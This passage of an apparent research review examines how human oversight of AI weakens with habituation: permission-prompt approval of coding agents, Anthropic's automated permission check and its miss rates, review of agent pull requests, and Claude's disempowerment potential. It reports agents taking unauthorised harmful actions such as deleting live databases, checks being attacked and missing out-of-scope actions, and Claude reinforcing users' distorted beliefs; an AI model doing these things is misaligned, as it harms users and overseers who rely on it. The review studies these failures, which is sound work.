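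Even if we take the decline in the catch rate at face value, habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time. When the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, 95 of every 100 dangerous commands get through instead of 83, an increase of 14%. If testers had stopped reading altogether, the harm could have risen by only a fifth, because the limit 1/(1 − c) is 1.2 for a catch rate of 17%. Some testers may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in earlier work, but a single short test with a person would still have revealed most of the weakness.

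Developers working on their own projects may well be more careful than the testers, who did not own the code and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that an artificial setting doesn't by itself make people approve nearly everything. Yan recruited people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and banking, with nothing real at stake. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, and participants blocked these about 60% of the time. The rate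 was 68% excluding the one they allowed most often, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would have welcomed.

Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and they answered only 18 prompts. Unwanted actions were also common, at 7 in 18, whereas the professional testers saw a single dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. The low-prevalence effect would lead the testers to miss more. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but a developer can control at least two of them, the wording and the number of prompts.

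### Why people approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". The same person said there were too many to go through. Others approved requests without much thought because they had a deadline, or because an approval every ten seconds would cancel out the time the agent saved.

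Only some of this is habituation. A developer with three hours to deliver knows they aren't reading the prompts, and a more striking prompt would not give them more time. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. A system that learned from these approvals could treat those a user gave out of fatigue as standing permission.

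In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they actually do this, a 97% approval rate could be compatible with good protection, because the requests they approve without checking would be the harmless ones.

The tester experiment counts against that, because 86% of testers approved the planted command even though it was clearly dangerous. A person can give a risky prompt more scrutiny only after reading enough of it to notice the risk.

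Knowing about the dangers does not seem to help either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected services, at 36%, so developers made some allowance for risk. But among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may have come first and given these developers more incidents to know about.

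### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, had given a more favourable picture of experienced users. It compared Claude Code sessions by the number of earlier sessions on the same account. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

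Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they now let it work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. This conclusion is plausible, and the new approach may be a better use of a developer's attention than reading hundreds of commands. It is harder to say whether it protects as well as approving each step.

Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from differences between users. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also started everyone with manual approval at the time, so some users may have switched as soon as they found the setting, rather than after gradually coming to trust the agent.

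The increase in interruptions does not necessarily mean more supervision overall. Once users switch prompts off, they can no longer correct the agent by rejecting a command and can only interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. Harder tasks would also need more input from the user, as Anthropic acknowledges. Among the company's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so intervening less may have been reasonable.

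People's reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The company did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of developers. More than half (57%) watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their reasons included a misunderstood task or wrong direction (65%) and a risky or destructive command (34%). So developers do supervise the agent, a third of them at least sometimes for safety, but mostly to get the right work done.

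An interruption also helps only if the user sees the command coming or can undo it afterwards, whereas a prompt holds the command back until the user decides. Users can probably undo most commands. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. But interrupting an agent a few seconds after it has emailed a customer or deleted data that has no backup is no substitute for a prompt that the user reads.

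If experienced users were making up for looser approval, developers who gave their agents more autonomy should also have used more safeguards or reviewed the remaining requests more closely. Wu and colleagues tested for this and found evidence of neither. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of development work with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy approved actions without close review significantly more often. None of the 110 combinations of autonomy and safeguard use showed a significant association. The data are self-reports from one moment, the correlations are modest, and some respondents may have skipped the prompts because they were watching the output. Still, the results make it hard to accept that the change in the form of oversight left the protection against dangerous actions intact.

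### An automated check in the user's place

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In its auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

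The check did far better than the testers on the commands from the tester experiment. Anthropic reports that it blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and that this rate stayed flat regardless of session length. Combining the check with the testers' decisions would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers had rejected just six of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

Anthropic had earlier tried the check on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the two results don't show that the check has improved. The real cases may also have been less obvious than the planted commands, which were chosen for being clearly dangerous.

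The 52 cases can't be used to compare the check with a human reviewer, because some were added to the collection when an employee refused the action, which makes the human catch rate for those cases 100% by construction. The company wrote that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

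Anthropic designed the experiment, chose the product to test and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Its business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes offered for review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. An independent study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that automated checks in three products, including Claude Code, approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when requests left the limits unstated, and 8% to 26% when requests stated them.

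Data from users with real work at risk partly addresses the objection that the testers were not working on their own code. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the tasks they set, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

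### How users may adapt to the check

The comparison of 13.6% with 89% does not account for changes in how people use the agent. The company promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave an agent running for hours on a large task, which increases the number of actions it takes and may include riskier ones.

The testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the check let through 11%, so for people who review like the testers, exposure to such commands would have to grow almost eightfold to bring the harm back to its old level. The figures from flagged sessions show a smaller difference, and on those it would have to grow about 2.6 times. A 25% increase in pull requests is far below both figures, although it measures finished work and not the number of dangerous commands.

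A careful reviewer, however, who used to catch 95% of dangerous commands and now leaves the decision to a check that catches 89%, lets through more than twice as many from the first day. Such reviewers may be rare, but they may also be the people companies trust with their most sensitive systems.

Users could also weaken the check by no longer stating what the agent may touch. The check works much better when requests include this, but people who get used to writing short, loose instructions may leave it out. They may also stop watching the output, and so stop interrupting the agent. In February, Anthropic presented these interruptions as the new form of oversight.

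Fewer prompts may not make people better at judging the ones that remain. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participants. This group blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, no better than the 60% blocked by people who decided on all 18. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so fewer prompts might help only over a longer period.

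A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow an action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time, and 114 of the 140 rules had it ask. When it asked, the group approved two thirds of the unwanted actions, and overall they blocked only about 40% of all unwanted actions. They still reported feeling about as much in control as the other two groups.

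## Human review of code written by AI agents

When a developer approves a bad edit by a coding agent, the mistake has usually not reached anyone else yet. On most shared projects, new code first goes into a pull request, which shows every line added or removed. A reviewer can comment on individual lines, then approve the pull request, ask for changes or just leave remarks. If the project accepts the pull request, it merges the code into the shared software.

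Review and permission prompts catch different failures. A prompt can stop an agent from deleting a database, while a review comes too late to prevent the deletion. But a review can catch a security flaw in a new function in time, because the flaw usually does no damage until the code is merged and running. The reviewer can also see the whole change at once, with no agent waiting for an answer. The habits behind the 97% approval rate for prompts, or behind the testers' failure to reject a planted command, therefore may not carry over to review.

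If two checks can each catch a flaw and they work independently, the share of such flaws that gets past both is (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the checks' catch rates. If each catches half, a quarter get through. The checks are often not independent, because the same person may do both. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.1% of agents' pull requests in public projects were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written code was 21.5%.

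### Four hundred repeat reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* tests whether reviewers become less strict with experience. Its researchers used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and picked out the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of them. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. (The rates are low partly because many reviews only leave comments.)

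Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. Most of that 20% had never approved an agent's pull request. The median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so chance alone would change many individual rates, but it should have lowered about as many as it raised.

The study's larger figure, a rise from 27.9% to 42.4%, is a less reliable measure of how individuals changed. It comes from sorting all the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time and dividing the list into ten equal parts. As the researchers describe the method, a review's position depends on how many reviews that person had already written. Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, so they would contribute nothing to the last four parts. If the most prolific reviewers were more approving from the start, some of the 14.5-point rise comes from their larger share of the later reviews.

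Across the same ten parts, the share of reviews in which the reviewer asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on individual lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's early reviews to 13.5 hours in their late ones. That includes waiting time in a queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read more slowly.

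### What the controls rule out

Agents may have written better code as 2025 went on, in which case approval should track the date more closely than each reviewer's experience. A separate regression for each of 343 reviewers predicted approval from the date and the number of earlier reviews. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. This favours experience, but only weakly, because a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects well.

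Later pull requests might also have been easier to approve because their code was simpler or better. They were not smaller, since the median number of changed lines stayed flat.

The researchers collected 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects to test whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' code and 37.8% of human code. By June they approved agents' code about 10 percentage points more often, while the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%. General leniency can't explain that, but improvements in the agents could, as could a change in which tasks people kept for themselves. The comparison can't rule out the second explanation because it uses monthly averages, and only 26 reviewers had enough data for a within-person comparison.

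The researchers also looked at 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent, to see whether improvement in a single product explained the rise in approval. Approval rose by similar amounts for OpenAI's Codex (9.4 points), GitHub's Copilot (9.8) and Cognition's Devin (8.7), which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But all three agents received updates during 2025 and may have improved together. The similarity also disappears in the wider group of repeat reviewers, where approval rose 9.1 points for Copilot but only 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex. The last two rises are small enough to be due to chance.

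### Trust, workload or habituation

*Habituation at the Gate* considers three explanations for the rise in approvals, which predict different things.

| Explanation | Why approvals rise | Defects per approved pull request | If the workload falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Agents improve, or reviewers learn which changes are safe | Steady or falling | Little changes |
| Workload | Reviewers run out of time to look closely | Rising, unless agents improve | Reviewers look more closely again |
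| Habituation | A long run of harmless changes dulls attention | Rising, unless agents improve | Attention stays low |

The researchers favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because reviewers also left fewer comments. They think a reviewer with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly. They also found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

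More approvals and fewer comments don't necessarily mean that people are reading agents' code less. People comment when they find something wrong, so better code would produce both. Reviewers also use comments to give agents commands. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 26% of human review comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A reviewer who needed to give fewer commands would comment less, even if they read just as much of the code.

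Some of the later rise in approvals may also have come from reviewers correcting an initial suspicion that was too strong. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones.

The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records up to April 2026. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

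The share of reviews with comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the review load doubled, so the number of commented reviews rose slightly. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and approved the rest without comment. If they had mainly grown careless through habituation, there would be no obvious reason for the number of commented reviews to hold steady. They were also not especially lax with AI-written code, which drew about 9% more human comments than comparable code by the same author in the same month.

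Other evidence suggests that oversight was growing. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human code. They present this as the opposite of habituation. But they counted whether anyone reviewed the code, and reviewers can become quicker to approve even when a project requires review of every pull request. They also warn that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer.

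### Why approval rates can't settle the dispute

*Habituation at the Gate* does not measure the quality of the agents' code, as its researchers acknowledge, so the rise in approvals could reflect better code or less careful review.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 pull requests contain a serious defect and that reviewers catch half of those. They send back 10 and let 10 through. If the agent improves until only 10 are defective, and reviewers still catch half, they send back 5 and let 5 through. If the agent stays the same but reviewers catch only a quarter, they also send back 5, but let 15 through. Approvals rise from 90% to 95% in both cases, but the number of defects that get through halves in the first and rises by half in the second. A static evaluation of the agent would detect the improvement in its code but could not detect the decline in review.

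### Defects in merged code

Several studies from 2026 counted what went wrong after projects merged agents' code. They don't break the results down by the reviewer's experience, so they can't show whether review got worse as people got used to agents.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. Not all of these defects got past a human reviewer, because much of the code never had one. In the projects that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compared, human reviewers took part in about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a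 person had written them.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often merged pull requests were followed within 90 days by a revert, which undoes an earlier change. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for humans, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from humans. The comparison is rough because it counted any apparent revert in the file that the pull request had changed most, which may have undone someone else's work. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests also came from projects outside the human comparison group.

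Careful studies of merged code can disagree because they measure it differently. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran five published study designs on one dataset and found that a single measurement choice could change the result of each. For example, an earlier finding that agents' code needs more corrective maintenance depended on the method used to classify the reason for each edit.

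Security flaws are the most worrying case, because they can go unnoticed for a long time. Kraishan found code patterns associated with security weaknesses in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, but pattern matching doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit them. Reviewers seem to take extra care with agents' security-related changes, which is the kind of selectivity justified trust requires. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), projects merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, 17.7 points below the rate for human ones, while the gap for other pull requests was 6.2 points. But being stricter did not necessarily make reviewers better at finding dangerous flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that they often missed recurring weaknesses in the security patches they accepted, while rejecting other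 changes over minor issues.

Data from the company whose review load doubled come closest to testing whether thinner review did damage. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that were reverted declined slightly. The number of reverts per developer still rose by about 40%, because developers were submitting about 80% more pull requests. By this crude measure, the rise in N in the formula for harm outweighed the fall in the rate. Human reviewers may also have contributed little to the stable rate, since the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

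### How reviewers save effort

Interviews suggest some reasons why people might miss defects. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers found agents' code harder to review than their own because they had not worked through the problem themselves. They also had to reread everything after each fix in case the agent had changed something else.

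To cope with reviewing agents' code, the interviewed developers took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the code for anything odd, and some trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer still read and approved every line. The interviews show that developers use these shortcuts, but not how often the shortcuts fail or whether developers use them more with experience.

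The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how relying on tests can go wrong. Its 36 participants worked on code with silent defects that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants checked further in 65 of 71 cases, but their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. The defect remained in 43 cases, and in 34 of those, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

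Participants then saw how their first-round solutions had performed. In the second round, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their checks were better targeted, perhaps because of the feedback or practice. Experience can therefore help people catch more defects when they find out what they missed, but a reviewer who approves a subtle flaw may not find out for months.

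In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue, more pessimistically, that overseeing AI wears down the skills oversight requires. It is a position paper without new measurements, and its account of coding agents draws partly on the same 17 interviews, from a study Passi helped conduct. They also warn of a form of co-adaptation, but give no evidence that it has happened. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour code and summaries that look convincing over ones that are correct.

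### Data that could settle it

One of their proposals is to plant known errors in agents' work, much like the test recommended for financial firms. Repeating this with the same reviewers and equally difficult errors would measure the catch rate directly and help test the explanations. If the catch rate fell under a steady workload, that would suggest habituation. If it recovered when the queue shortened, that would suggest workload was the cause. If it held steady while approvals rose, better code would be the more likely explanation.

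To measure harm, researchers would also need to link each approval to later bugs, reverts and security flaws, then compare defects per 100 approved pull requests between each reviewer's early and late work. They would need to adjust for the difficulty of the changes and track every pull request for the same length of time, probably a year or more for security flaws. Independent experts could re-examine a random sample of the approved code to look for defects that nobody has found yet.

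## How chatbot users change over months of use

Most studies that track individual chatbot users over time have followed only a few people, but Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot is an exception. The users it tracked ended up writing much the same kinds of messages as when they started, unlike drivers, who learned the timing of Autopilot's reminders within a month.

### Twelve thousand Copilot users

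Hicke and Tomlinson had every conversation from Copilot's English-language version between January and September 2024. The records didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers dropped everyone who had used Copilot before April and assumed that most of the remaining users were new.

Hicke and Tomlinson then drew two samples. The first took about 1,000 random conversations from each day between April and September, to show what users as a whole were doing. The second contained the full histories of 11,905 people, with 812,650 conversations in all. For this sample, they picked about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more, because most people use Copilot on only a few days and a random sample of people would have included few heavy users. They reported results separately for light users (1 to 10 active days), medium users (11 to 25)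 and heavy users (26 or more).

Hicke and Tomlinson measured how much people used Copilot, how complex their messages were (judged by sentence length), whether Copilot completed the task, what the user wanted and what the conversation was about. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each conversation for the last three. To measure individual change, the researchers split each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last.

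People's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0% to 2%. People also used chatbots for about 10% to 30% fewer purposes and subjects. Among light users, no single purpose became significantly more or less common.

Light and heavy Copilot users differed from each other about ten times as much as individual users changed over time. Heavy users wrote more complex messages, did more professional and creative work and completed more of their tasks. They had used Copilot differently from the start, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show that practice made them better.

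### How a population changes when individuals don't

Copilot's users as a group changed much more than individual users did. Between the first and last ten days of the period, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. More complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The average message became about 1.5 times as complex. The group therefore changed more than three times as much as individuals in message complexity, compared with three times as much overall.

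A change in the mix of users can produce such a trend even if no one learns anything. This effect is especially strong where most people stay for only a few days, because newcomers keep replacing them and the few who stay longer barely affect the average.

Hicke and Tomlinson tested this explanation on people who had used Copilot on only one to four days and so had very little time to learn. Yet those who started later already differed from those who started earlier, in the same direction as the population trend.

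New users can also lower the average sophistication of requests. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and the average request became slightly less sophisticated. Anthropic attributes the change partly to an influx of casual users. Developers therefore can't assume that later users will be more or less skilled than earlier ones, and need to test on requests from recently opened accounts.

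### Why WildChat misrepresents ordinary users

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations that researchers have used to study behaviour, train models and build benchmarks. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in return for permission to publish the conversations. The website probably attracted technically minded people, and the prospect of publication may have put off people who wanted to discuss private problems.

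The subjects people raised show how unusual WildChat's users are.

| Share of conversations | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Even people who appear in WildChat on only a few days made requests more like those of Copilot's heavy users. This may be because Hicke and Tomlinson had to identify WildChat's users by scrambled internet addresses, so a heavy user whose address kept changing would look like several light ones. But changing addresses can't explain why WildChat as a whole contains so much programming and fiction.

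WildChat also contains many prompts built from repeated templates, which usually come from a program rather than a person typing. These prompts make up 39% of the full collection, and one template accounts for 6%. Most of the most common templates arrived in bursts after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out the later data.

This matters for safety studies that use WildChat to estimate how common each kind of request is, the D in the formula for harm. Yu and colleagues estimated about 900 unrefused sexual requests per 100,000 queries by assuming that 5.93% of requests were sexual, as in WildChat. If many of those came from people writing fiction, the share could be much lower on a product like Copilot, where light users did about a sixth as much creative writing. If sexual requests were also a sixth as common there, the estimate would fall to about 150. That figure is only illustrative,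 because nobody has shown that products with less creative writing also get fewer sexual requests, and Hicke and Tomlinson's separate category for pornography was below 1% among light users in both datasets.

WildChat is still useful for comparing how often models fail on the same varied requests. It is much less useful for estimating how often a typical user will encounter a failure, or for testing how a model handles short, vague messages from beginners.

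### What the Copilot records could miss

In 2024 most people used Copilot to look up facts, which left them little to learn about using it. Someone who uses a 2026 chatbot to plan a business or manage an illness has more reason to develop new habits. The study also reports averages, so if half the users became more trusting in what they asked and half became more cautious, the average would hardly change. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that individuals may have changed in different directions.

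Splitting each history into four could also hide fast learning. For someone active on 40 days, the first part covers ten days, so the starting figure would already include anything they learned on the first day. Hicke and Tomlinson cite Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), who studied WildChat and concluded that people form their habits of expression in their first three to five conversations. People may therefore adapt quickly and then stop, much like the Volvo drivers who were distracted from the beginning. If so, a test with several chatbot sessions per participant might capture most of their prompting habits without running for months.

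The measure of task completion is weak. When Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled the same 300 WildChat conversations, they agreed on 62%. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's kappas against them were 0.29 and 0.12. Many disagreements were over conversations without a definite task, such as one in which the user just wrote "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion mainly as a sign of how concrete the user's task was, so the rise of 0% to 2% is little evidence of whether people got better answers.

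The study also measured neither harm nor reliance, which is a more serious gap for safety. A person who checked every answer in April and none by September could leave almost identical records in both months if they kept asking the same kinds of questions. In the formula, the Copilot data describe N and D but not c, the catch rate. The drivers and code reviewers seemed to change mainly in how closely they paid attention, which a record of requests would not show.

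People's ability to catch errors may decline too. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news. By the fourth week, however, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. If the items were equally hard, people were losing some of the skill they need to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

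### Shorter prompts and longer membership

Other evidence that seems to show people learning to use chatbots compares different people rather than following the same people over time. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. They labelled how each prompt made its request and whether it contained a politeness marker, such as "please".

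By 2025, prompts were more indirect and fragmentary, and fewer were polite. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from naming the requested action to leaving it implied. For example, a user might paste in a song with "Here's the song" instead of asking for a translation. Šekrst and Karlić suggest users had learned that ChatGPT could infer what they wanted.

That is a reasonable explanation, but the study did not follow the same users, and new users could have brought different habits. The 2025 sample also contained a larger share of follow-up messages (58.3% compared with 53.8%), which can leave more unsaid because the earlier conversation supplies context. This difference could account for at most about 4.5 of the 14.9 points, so most of the change needs another explanation.

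The change could affect safeguards that depend on what the user writes. Automated permission checks for coding agents made far fewer mistakes when requests stated their limits explicitly. Šekrst and Karlić studied only chat, but if people also come to leave things implied with agents, those checks will have less information to work with.

Anthropic's comparison of newer and longer-term Claude users has the same weakness. Longer-term users had more successful conversations, by about 4 percentage points even after the company controlled for task, model, country and type of use. They were also less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to work through it with Claude in several steps. If experience caused this, it would count against the idea that people generally supervise AI less as they get used to it. But the longest-standing users were more likely to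 bring AI research and software work, while newer ones were more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores. The Copilot result also gives reason to expect that much of the gap was there from the start.

### A survey in which willingness to delegate fell

Americans' stated willingness to hand tasks to AI and disclose information to it fell in a study that surveyed more than 1,000 people six times over ten months, according to a summary by the podcast network WRKdefined. Willingness fell especially for personally meaningful activities, but stayed fairly stable for delegating professional writing.

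The description matches a panel that the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, ran from September 2024 to July 2025. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* lists willingness to delegate and to disclose among its subjects. Ehrhardt's conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the last. Because 57% had left by the last wave, a difference between first-wave and last-wave averages could partly reflect which people stayed in the panel, not just how people changed. Ehrhardt's analysis partly avoids this problem by testing whether a change in how useful or creepy a person finds their favourite AI predicts that person's trust two months later.

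WRKdefined's summary interprets the decline as calibration, meaning people learned which tasks suit AI. The stable figures for professional writing fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a general worsening of opinion about AI that affected personal matters most. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey with one wave before the boom and one after, found that the share of answers rejecting a use of AI as "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. People can form such views from the news, without a bad experience with a chatbot, in which case the fall in willingness would not count as adaptation.

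People also may not delegate to AI in the way they say they would. Someone may say in a survey that they wouldn't let AI handle a family quarrel, then a month later ask it to write a message to a relative they are quarrelling with.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic researchers searched real conversations for signs that people were handing over this kind of judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

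They took 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion covers cases such as Claude confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion covers users who rely on Claude to decide what is right or wrong, for instance whether a partner is "toxic".
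- Action distortion covers users who leave personal decisions or messages to Claude, for instance by sending its break-up text word for word.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations on each scale. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

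Even fewer conversations showed clear signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief (0.048%) or regretted an action that Claude had shaped (0.018%). These are probably underestimates, because people don't always return to the chatbot to report what happened.

The ratings are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all except those a human rated "severe".

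Users asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted what it gave them. In most of the patterns of reality distortion the researchers identified, the distortion grew over the conversation as Claude agreed with a belief, the user built on it, and Claude agreed again. A test that sends the model a single message would miss this, even with the right opening message.

### Why the rate rose

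Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

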